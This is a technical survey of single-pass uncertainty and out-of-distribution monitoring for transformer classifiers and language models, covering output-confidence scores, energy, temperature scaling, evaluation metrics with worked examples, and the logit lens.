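# Single-pass uncertainty and out-of-distribution monitoring for transformer models without auxiliary heads

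## What one forward pass exposes, and what a monitor must detect

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, turns an input into probabilities over possible answers. Applications often keep only the most likely answer. The probabilities are an imperfect guide to mistakes because the network can give a wrong answer a probability near 1, especially when the input is unlike its training data. Uncertainty estimation aims to compute a score that rises when an answer deserves less trust. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has a narrower aim, which is to compute a score that rises when the input is of a kind absent from the training data.

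The methods that use the least compute to estimate uncertainty or detect out-of-distribution inputs take a score from a single forward pass, meaning one run of an input through the model. They can do this because the pass computes far more than the answer it returns. A monitor compares the score with a threshold and, if the score crosses it, withholds the answer, passes the case to a person or logs a warning.

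### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens: word pieces for text, small square patches for an image. It turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first lets every token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that sum to one. Those proportions form the attention pattern. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds its result to what was already there. For one token at layer $l$,

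$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ comes from attention and $m_l$ from the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. (Some older models, BERT among them, also rescale the sum after each addition.) After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$. The product holds one number, a logit, for every possible answer, and the softmax function turns logits into the output distribution:

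$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Every layer adds to the same sum, so hidden states from different depths have the same dimension. A monitor can therefore compare them or apply the output matrix to an early one.

A single forward pass produces a large amount of intermediate data. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention patterns, and its hidden states are 768 numbers long, so assigning one label to a 100-token text produces 1,200 hidden states and 144 attention patterns. Reading them takes little computation compared with producing them. Attention is a partial exception, because much of the fast software for running these models computes the patterns in fragments and never stores them whole. People who can use a model only through a company's interface may see nothing but text. Nearly all the single-pass methods for language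 models surveyed in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) need access to the model's internals or at least to its token probabilities.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, in which every token can attend to the tokens before and after it. To classify a text, the model places a [CLS] token at the front and applies the output matrix, with one row per class, to that token's final vector. Many vision transformers do the same with image patches. The [CLS] vector is a pooled token, one vector that represents the whole input. The mean of all token vectors is a common alternative.

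A decoder, the design behind chatbots, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Its output matrix has one row for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its output distribution predicts the next token. To generate text, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, so one ordinary forward pass produces one token. The natural pooled token in a decoder is the last one, because only that position can attend to the entire input.

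A classifier produces one distribution per input, over a short fixed list of classes, while a generator produces one per token. A monitor for a generator therefore needs a rule for combining, say, two hundred distributions into one warning. A flat distribution in a generator may also mean only that there are several good ways to phrase the next few words.

### Three targets

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears. The classifier may label a clear photograph of a bear "ape", which is a wrong answer on a familiar input. It may receive a corrupted input, such as a bear photographed through a dirty lens, which still has a right answer that the model may well give. Or it may receive an OOD input, such as a meerkat or a house number, for which neither label can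 be right.

Researchers often claim to detect failures in general but test only one of the three. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to separate research fields with separate test procedures. They most sharply criticize the usual test for OOD detection, which measures how well a score predicts whether an input came from another dataset, regardless of the classifier's output. Under that test, an alarm on a misclassified in-distribution image counts as an error.

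It is unclear whether a monitor should flag corrupted inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the model recognizes a bear in a blurred photo, an alarm could be useful because the camera needs cleaning, or it could be a nuisance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that designers try to keep a model's output steady under such harmless changes, so a monitor that relies on the output to detect them conflicts with that goal. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers also disagree on the term "OOD", with some reserving it for new classes and others including changes of style or context. The distinction is even less clear for a language model with no fixed list of labels, since it can answer a question on an unfamiliar topic correctly.

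The distinction matters because no single score catches everything, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They applied 21 scores to 56 image classifiers that shared one architecture and one training set, ImageNet, but followed different training recipes. The table gives AUROC values for three of the scores. AUROC is the probability that a random case from the group that should score higher outscores a random case from the other group, and guessing gives 0.5.

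| Score | Right vs wrong answers | Right answers vs OOD | Wrong answers vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM (feature correlations at many depths) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but performs at about chance level on the model's own mistakes. Maximum probability detects mistakes well but has trouble distinguishing a misclassified familiar image from an OOD one. This is harmless if the operator wants to stop both, but serious if mistakes go to a reviewer while novel inputs go to a team that collects new training data. These results come from ResNet-50s, which are convolutional networks rather than transformers, though Krumpl and colleagues report that a preliminary check on vision transformers supports their main findings.

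The split exists because doubt about the label and doubt about the input are different things. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier shown an aeroplane, which it may confidently label a dog if some feature of the plane falls on the dog side of the boundary. A photograph similar to the training data can also show two objects, which leaves the label uncertain even though the input is familiar. In 2023, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, made the same point with handwritten digits, adding deliberately ambiguous ones to the training set. The entropy of the output distribution separated ambiguous digits from clear ones but could not pick out pictures of clothing, while the density of training features around an input did the reverse.

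The literature calls the first kind of doubt aleatoric (from ambiguity or noise in the data) and the second epistemic (from a lack of training data). Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, conclude that catching wrong answers is harder than OOD detection because it requires both kinds, whereas OOD detection requires only the epistemic kind. Li, Lu and colleagues would disagree that epistemic uncertainty is enough for OOD detection. With unlimited data on cats and dogs, epistemic uncertainty about the model's parameters would shrink to zero, so it could not be used to detect an image of an aeroplane, which would still be out of distribution.

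One practical option is to use two scores instead of one. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each score and accept an answer only if the input looks familiar and the prediction looks trustworthy. In their tests on image classifiers, the gains were clear when the OOD images were very different from the training set, but marginal when they were similar. They also show that measuring only one target can hide a problem with the other. On a small classifier, training with CutMix, which blends images together, improved detection of OOD images but made the classifier's confidence a worse guide to errors on familiar ones.

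An OOD score can reliably detect that inputs have changed without identifying how. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated every kind of shifted image from the originals, but the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped so much that they seldom identified the kind.

### What "without auxiliary heads" allows

An auxiliary head is a trained network attached to the model to produce an extra output. Methods described as having no auxiliary heads still differ a good deal in what someone must fit before the monitor works.

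Maximum probability and entropy need no fitting. Both come directly from the output distribution, and they can rank inputs from least to most doubtful on any classifier. Turning that ranking into alarms requires a threshold, and setting one requires a sample of ordinary inputs and a decision about how many false alarms are tolerable.

Distance methods also need stored statistics of the training features, typically the mean feature vector of each class and a covariance matrix that describes how the features spread. Mukhoti and colleagues obtain theirs from one pass through the training set, with no further training. At BERT's 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix has only about 590,000 entries, but their method keeps one per class, and a thousand of them would exceed the size of BERT itself. The method also requires a constraint on the network during training, without which OOD inputs can land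 among familiar ones in feature space, so it does not fit every existing model even though it adds no head. For large language models, the training data is usually unavailable, and statistics from substitute data can be misleading. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) estimated statistics of a small text classifier's parameters from one newsgroup topic at a time, and each estimate understated uncertainty on its own topic. Feature statistics from an unbalanced sample plausibly carry the same risk.

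Some monitors fit a handful of weights to combine several scores. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for small devices that runs without auxiliary heads, but it combines four signals in a logistic formula whose five parameters are fitted to labelled examples of right and wrong predictions.

Fitting a monitor to labelled mistakes is a borderline case, and it matters because the monitor's advantage may come from the labels rather than the internal signal it is meant to showcase. Beigelman and Freiman (2026) provide a useful control in *LogitDynamics*. They fitted a linear classifier to only the highest final logits of a vision transformer, and it beat plain entropy at finding errors on all three of their datasets. A combination of internal signals therefore has to beat a fitted version of output confidence, not just the raw number. Fitted weights also depend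 on which failures are in the sample, so a formula tuned on blur and noise may not detect other kinds of failure.

The phrase "without auxiliary heads" excludes several kinds of methods. Early-exit networks have trained classifiers at intermediate layers. Probes are small classifiers trained on hidden states, and trained uncertainty predictors learn to output the chance of an error. Beigelman and Freiman's full method is also excluded, because it trains a linear head for each layer it reads. With 1,024 features and a thousand classes, each head has about a million weights. All of these methods can still run within one forward pass, and Ou and colleagues classify many trained methods as "single-pass", so you can't tell from that label alone whether a monitor works on an unmodified model.

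### Why repeated and backward passes cost more

The main alternatives to single-pass monitoring use several forward passes and measure how much the outputs disagree. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on in use and runs the same input perhaps 50 times, the number in Jaeger and colleagues' tests. It needs no extra memory for weights. But according to Vazhentsev and colleagues, the standard form outperforms plain maximum probability on transformers only when every dropout layer is active, so the runs cannot share the early layers and 50 runs take nearly as much compute as 50 full passes. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the model from different starting points and compares their outputs, which multiplies storage and the compute needed for training and inference. Grünefeld and colleagues could use neither method on the four language models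 they tested, because the models had not been trained with dropout and an ensemble would have meant training several language models.

The remaining option for generative models is to resample answers. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, draws about ten answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Each answer takes a forward pass for every token it contains, and the grouping needs a second model.

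Gradient methods take a different route. They ask how far the probability of an answer would move if the model's parameters were slightly different. With $g$ for the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters $\theta$, Grünefeld and colleagues approximate

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g \approx \lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where the second step assumes that all parameters are equally and independently uncertain. The gradient requires a backward pass. For each matrix multiplication on the way forward, the backward pass performs two of similar size, so it costs roughly twice the arithmetic, and the machine must hold on to intermediate results that ordinary use throws away. That is still far cheaper than resampling. Beyond producing the answer itself, their method took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor, against 5.2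 to 11.3 seconds for semantic entropy.

The evidence is mixed on whether the extra computation gives a better warning. In the same study, $p(1-p)$, averaged over the tokens of the answer and available from the forward pass alone, reached an AUROC of 0.60 for wrong answers on each of two question sets. Semantic entropy reached 0.55 and 0.54, and the gradient norm by itself 0.52 and 0.55. Adding the gradient to $p(1-p)$ raised the AUROC to 0.63 on one set and made no significant difference on the other. Ou and colleagues ranked 16 methods on small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The top two were resampling methods that measure how much the sampled answers resemble one another. Just behind them was the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which requires no extra computation. The results in both comparisons come from models of at most about 14 billion parameters,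 which is small by the standards of 2026. Resampling probably does carry extra information, but on these figures a forward-pass score is a serious competitor even when computation is not a constraint.

### How to read the metrics

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It is easier to compute by counting pairs. Suppose four right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.9. There are eight right–wrong pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all four right ones and the one at 0.5 outscores three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. (A tie would count as half.)

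AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are genuine and recall is the share of bad cases caught. In the same list, ranked from the highest score down, precision is 1/1 at the first wrong answer and 2/3 at the second. The average of the two, 0.83, is the usual estimate of the area. If right answers were ten times as common, with the same scores, AUROC would stay at 0.875, but precision at the second wrong answer would fall to 2/12 and AUPRC to 0.58.

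This sensitivity makes AUPRC informative when bad cases are rare, but it also means that values from different datasets cannot be compared directly, because random guessing scores about the same as the share of bad cases. In Beigelman and Freiman's tests, entropy reached an AUPRC of 0.70 on a set of scenes where the model erred 44.5% of the time, and 0.40 on a set of small images where it erred 6.9% of the time. The score of 0.40 is nearly six times the guessing level for its dataset, while 0.70 is about one and a half times.

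The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of good cases a monitor flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of bad cases. Many OOD papers reverse the measure, often written FPR@95, by accepting 95% of familiar inputs and reporting the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. Li, Lu and colleagues follow this second convention, under which guessing yields 0.95. Across 14 image classifiers, the false positive rate for scores based on the output distribution averaged above 0.60. For BART, a text transformer that they tested on sentence-pair classification, it was above 0.95 on one outside dataset, no better than chance. However, that dataset poses the same task with sentences from another source, so BART may have answered many of the items correctly, and a monitor for wrong answers should not flag those items.

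Calibration error concerns something else, namely whether stated probabilities match how often the model is right. The standard version sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero. But its confidence is useless for monitoring because it is the same for right and wrong answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration error also has no meaning for a distance or similarity score until someone converts that score into a probability.

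The fraction of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common bad inputs are. A score with an AUROC of 0.95 would be better than any in the table above. If the scores of good and bad inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of good inputs catches about 75% of bad ones. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are bad, that makes 75 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, so 87% of alarms are false. Lowering the threshold to catch 95 of the 100 raises the false alarms to about 2,450. If instead 2,000 of the inputs are bad, roughly the error rate of Beigelman and Freiman's model on ImageNet, the same score with the first threshold gives about 1,500 genuine alarms and 400 false ones. Test sets for OOD detection often contain thousands of OOD inputs, but a deployed system may meet very few, so estimating the fraction of false alarms from a published AUROC also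 requires an estimate of how common bad inputs will be in deployment.

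## Confidence read from the output distribution

The simplest monitors use only the last step of the forward pass, in which the model converts its logits into probabilities. Five scores from this step recur in the literature. With $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ for the two largest logits and $p_{(1)}$ for the largest probability, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximum probability} &= p_{(1)}\\
\text{margin} &= z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}\\
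\text{entropy} &= -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\\
\text{maximum logit} &= z_{(1)}\\
\text{energy } E &= -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}
\end{aligned}$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Energy is the negative of a smoothed maximum over the logits, because the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials. High entropy or high energy indicates low confidence, as does a low value of any of the other three scores. Papers usually report negative energy, so that a higher number means higher confidence. The table gives all five scores for three invented outputs of a three-class model.

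| Output | Logits | Probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.965 | 4.0 | 0.18 | 4.0 | 4.04 |
| Near-tied | 6, 5.8, 0 | 0.549, 0.450, 0.001 | 0.549 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 6.60 |
| Flat | 3.5, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.502, 0.249, 0.249 | 0.502 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 3.5 | 4.19 |

Maximum probability and entropy both rank the sharp output as the safest and the flat one as the most doubtful. The margin also ranks the sharp output as the safest, but it ranks the near-tied output as the most doubtful because that output's top class has one strong rival, while the flat output's top class has two weaker ones. Maximum logit and negative energy both rank the near-tied output as the safest, and negative energy also ranks the sharp output last. A monitor based on energy would therefore flag the sharp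 output first, although maximum probability, entropy and the margin all rank it as the safest.

Maximum probability and entropy can also rank predictions differently. The probabilities (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) have a higher maximum than (0.5, 0.5, 0), which suggests more confidence, but also a higher entropy (1.00 against 0.69), which suggests less. Such cases are rare when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. For the ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the rank correlation between the two scores rounded to 1.000.

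### The 2016 baseline

Maximum probability became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. Their networks were small, and none was a transformer. Maximum probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 0.87 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 0.82 on film reviews. It detected OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.95 when a CIFAR-10 model received photographs of scenes, but only 0.75 when a text classifier received newsgroup topics left out of its training.

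The same experiments gave good reason not to treat the predicted probability as the chance that the prediction is correct. The CIFAR-10 model assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 0.80, and a digit classifier assigned random noise an average of 0.91. Detection of the noise still worked, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities, and a monitor that ranks inputs needs only their order to be right.

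### What softmax discards

Adding 100 to every logit changes no probability, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It discards their common level. Maximum logit and energy keep that level, and one identity links them to maximum probability:

$$\ln p_{(1)} = z_{(1)} - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{(1)} + E.$$

For the sharp output above, subtracting negative energy from the maximum logit gives 4 − 4.04 = −0.04, which is the logarithm of 0.965. Adding the same amount to every logit raises both quantities by that amount, so their difference stays the same.

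Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that this cancellation discards evidence that an input is familiar. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar photograph a maximum probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six outside datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, an average of 51% of the OOD images passed under maximum probability and 33% under energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so the gain was concentrated around that threshold. On images of textures, the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

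In practice, inputs like the training data often have lower energy, though this varies from model to model. Liu and colleagues also argued that training lowers the energy of such inputs, which would make energy a measure of how common an input is, but the usual training loss does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on the probability of the right class, which does not change when the same constant is added to all of an input's logits. A network could therefore shift each input's energy by a different amount without changing the loss.

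Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, measured that variation on models trained on ImageNet. At the same 95% threshold, maximum probability was the best of the three scores for a ResNet-50d, letting through 78% of OOD images against 86% for energy. Energy was best for MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, with 64% against 75% for maximum probability. For Swin, a vision transformer, maximum logit was best at 48%. These differences can arise because higher logits for the losing classes raise negative energy and lower maximum probability but don't affect maximum logit. The best score therefore depends on whether a model's losing logits are higher on familiar or unfamiliar images.

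The common level of the logits sometimes seems to carry little information. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often produced similar average logits for familiar and unfamiliar images. On familiar images, though, the top logit was higher and the others were lower. The researchers propose using the average gap between the top logit and the rest as a score. Like a probability, this gap is unaffected by the common level, but it does not flatten out near 1.

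Energy has a more basic weakness for catching wrong answers, because a strong rival class makes an output look safer. Beigelman and Freiman's tests on a large vision transformer fit this explanation. The table gives their AUPRC values for finding errors, where random guessing would score about the error rate.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
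| Margin | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Maximum logit | 0.540 | 0.368 | 0.697 |
| Energy | 0.417 | 0.358 | 0.654 |
| Error rate | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |

Energy came last on all three datasets. It also did worse than maximum probability and maximum logit on text. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) tested how well the three scores detect scientific abstracts from unknown subjects, using BERT and GPT-2, an early decoder, as the classifiers.

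The plain scores can outperform methods that take more computation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how stable the predicted label and its probability were across six slightly altered copies of each image. On ordinary test images, maximum probability predicted errors better on average than this consistency score in every model family they tried, including vision transformers. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, the difference was 0.057 in AUROC, even though the consistency score took 8 to 15 times the computation.

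### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so it cannot assign any to "none of these". An unfamiliar input gets a low maximum probability only if its logits happen to be close together, and nothing in ordinary training makes that happen.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the final hidden state, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, so the relative probability of two classes depends on the input only through $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot h$, even when the input belongs to neither class. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on images of cars and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

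In a network without a final normalisation, the length of the feature vector also affects confidence. If $h$ becomes five times longer, a logit gap of 1 grows to about 5 and the two-class probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99, with no new evidence about the class. A transformer's final normalisation limits this effect, but the feature vector of an unfamiliar input can still point in the direction of a known class.

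The five scores also cannot detect a change in the final vector, however unusual, if it leaves the logits unchanged. A three-class text classifier built on BERT has an output matrix with three rows of 768 weights, so its final vector can move in at least 765 independent directions without changing any logit. With a thousand classes, the matrix may cover all 768 directions, but Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that small movements in 767 of them still leave maximum probability unchanged to a first approximation. That count proves little by itself, since the same is true of any smooth score that reduces the vector to one number. More importantly, the one remaining direction comes from training to tell the known classes apart, and unfamiliar inputs may not differ in that direction.

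An attacker can exploit this. When Kalita and Singh made tiny adversarial changes to images, maximum probability separated clean images from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing because the altered images tended to receive higher confidence.

### What temperature scaling repairs

A classifier can rank its answers well and still report probabilities that are too high. The network in *ShiftGuard* had an average maximum probability of 0.981 on a sample where it was right 92.4% of the time. Temperature scaling corrects such a gap by dividing every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

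$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Developers choose the temperature that minimises the average of $-\ln p$ on labelled examples kept out of training, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 1.58 would turn a probability of 0.981 into 0.924. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A chatbot's "temperature" setting uses the same formula to control how varied the text is. A monitor should compute its scores at one fixed temperature so that they don't change whenever that setting does.

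Temperature scaling helps much less with ranking inputs. Kalita and Singh say it leaves the ranking by maximum probability unchanged, but this is strictly true only with two classes. In the three-class example above, the near-tied output has a higher maximum probability than the flat one, 0.55 against 0.50. At a temperature of 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.60 for the near-tied output and 0.67 for the flat one. Lowering the temperature makes maximum probability depend more on the second most likely class, so it begins to rank outputs as the margin does.

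A temperature is also calibrated only for the distribution of inputs it was fitted on. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. A temperature fitted to the original images would stay calibrated only if average confidence fell by the same amounts, which the fitting procedure does not ensure. No temperature can calibrate confidence on inputs from new classes, because accuracy is zero and the maximum probability over $K$ classes is always at least $1/K$. If only the class frequencies change, the right fix is a separate adjustment for each class, which a single temperature cannot provide.

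### From one label to a whole answer

For a text generator, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives the mean log-probability.

The choice of which answer to score also matters. A sampled answer may have a low probability only because an unlikely token happened to be drawn. Greedy decoding avoids this by taking the most likely token at every step. Among scores that take little compute, the log-probability of the greedy answer is the closest counterpart to a classifier's maximum probability, though greedy decoding can miss the most probable full answer. For example, if the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability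 0.4, the greedy answer has probability 0.24. Another answer whose first token has probability 0.4 and whose continuation is certain would have probability 0.4, but greedy decoding would miss it.

The sum of token log-probabilities favors shorter answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. The mean has a different bias, as three invented answers show.

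| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | one at 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.511 |
| Short sentence | eight at 0.9 | −0.84 | −0.105 |
| Long sentence | nineteen at 0.98, one at 0.2 | −1.99 | −0.100 |

Suppose a model gives three answers: a single word with probability 0.6, a short sentence with little doubt at any token, and a long sentence with nineteen routine tokens and one at 0.2. Summing the token log-probabilities ranks the single word as the safest and the long sentence as the most doubtful, so the short sentence looks worse than a one-word guess. Taking the mean reverses the order, because the nineteen routine tokens hide the one at 0.2, which could be the date the user asked for. Taking the lowest token probability would expose that date, but it would also flag an unusual adjective.

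No formula for combining token probabilities can separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the fact. Suppose a model puts all its probability on answers that name Paris, but is equally likely to begin with "Paris", "It", "The" or "France's". The first token has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39 nats, exactly as for a model that divides its probability evenly among four cities, although only the second model is uncertain about the fact. Semantic entropy avoids this problem but requires resampling. Restricting the form of the answer, for example by asking for only a name or the letter of a multiple-choice option, is a remedy that takes less compute.

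High token probabilities can also mislead, because each is conditioned on the earlier tokens. If a model wrongly writes "Marie", it may then give "Curie" a probability of 0.99, so only the probability of "Marie" would reflect its uncertainty. These difficulties may partly explain why token probabilities predicted wrong answers only modestly well in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, though resampling did no better.

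### What later training does to token probabilities

Pre-training, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, favours accurate token probabilities. If a word follows a certain passage 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests with written answers, usually using the same loss as pretraining. The answers tend to share one style, which plausibly raises token probabilities by narrowing the choice of wording, without adding any knowledge of the facts.

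Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The model generates answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. If answer A is right with a chance of 0.7 and B with a chance of 0.3, and a right answer earns 1, the expected reward from choosing A with probability $p$ is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$. This keeps rising until $p = 1$. Developers commonly add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the earlier model $p_0$, and the optimum then becomes

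$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an accurate starting probability of 0.7 turns into 0.992, and one of 0.6 turns into 0.917.

Both new probabilities are far too high, but their order is unchanged, and dividing the logits by about 6 would correct most of the error. A model can therefore lose its calibration in this way and remain just as easy to monitor. In real training, rewards differ between kinds of question, so the ordering may get worse too. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before the later stages of training to 0.074 after them. These figures don't show whether the model's confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

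### Does confidence answer the right question?

All of these scores measure doubt about the label, and Li and colleagues argue that no refinement can turn this into a measure of doubt about the input. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and when Li and colleagues used only those photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against images of new classes was only about 0.6. Models were also as confident on striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as on familiar images, and the output-based scores performed at about chance level.

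Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *ImageNet-OOD*, using 31,807 images from 637 new classes, chosen to differ from ImageNet in content but as little as possible in style and source. Energy and more elaborate detectors were only slightly better than maximum probability at finding these new classes, and they were more sensitive to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Yang and colleagues attributed the apparent progress on older benchmarks to the fact that the newer scores no longer flagged familiar images that the model misclassified. The usual OOD test rewards this change, but it makes the scores less useful for catching mistakes.

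Some poor results come from errors in the test setup. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a test that labelled one of the model's own training classes as OOD. With that class removed from the training data, the same kind of detector scored 0.911. The detector did not use output probabilities, but the same mistake would distort a test of any score in this section.

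The main reply to the objection comes from Guérin and colleagues, who argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, whatever their origin. To make the point, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. Even when all the OOD inputs came from new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With corrupted or adversarial images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

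The reply changes the goal without making the scores any better at recognising new classes. Every answer to a new-class input is wrong, so an error monitor should catch those inputs too. How much this weakness matters depends on how common new-class inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, and the model errs on 20% of the familiar ones, which is 1,980 errors. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects only 495 of them, so at least 1,485 of those errors get through. In Li and colleagues' tests, maximum probability let through an average of 66.5% of OOD images at this threshold. At that rate, about 67 of the new-class inputs would also get through. Errors on familiar inputs are then by far the larger problem, and output confidence detects them best. If half the inputs came from new classes, about 3,300 of those would get through, compared with at most 1,000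 familiar errors.

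## Predictions read from each layer: divergence and persistence

Output confidence uses only the final layer's hidden state. Two answers can therefore have the same final probability even if every layer favoured the same label for one, while the favoured label for the other changed several times and settled only in the last layer. Several monitors score this difference, on the hypothesis that an answer is more likely to be wrong if it settles late or after many changes. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, and some of the results cited in its favour actually concern output confidence.

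### The logit lens

To compare predictions across layers, a monitor first has to get a prediction from a layer that normally doesn't produce one. The usual tool is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. The monitor takes the hidden state $h_l$ at the position that produces the answer, applies the model's own final normalisation, multiplies the result by the model's own output matrix and converts the logits into probabilities:

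$$z_l = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l), \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(z_l).$$

At the last layer this is the ordinary output. To see what it means at an earlier layer, write the final hidden state as the current one plus everything the remaining layers will add:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k).$$

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that the lens treats the sum of the remaining layers' updates as zero. It therefore shows what the model would output if those layers added nothing.

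In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer decoder, as it completed English idioms. After "every cloud has a silver", the most likely token was "fish" from layer 6 to 22 and "lining" from layer 23 onwards.

According to *PatchLens* (2026), the lens shows what is present in a hidden state, which may differ from what the model uses or will output. Later layers can overwrite the top token, and information they depend on may never appear as a top token. The lens readings therefore don't establish that the model was going to answer "fish" until layer 23.

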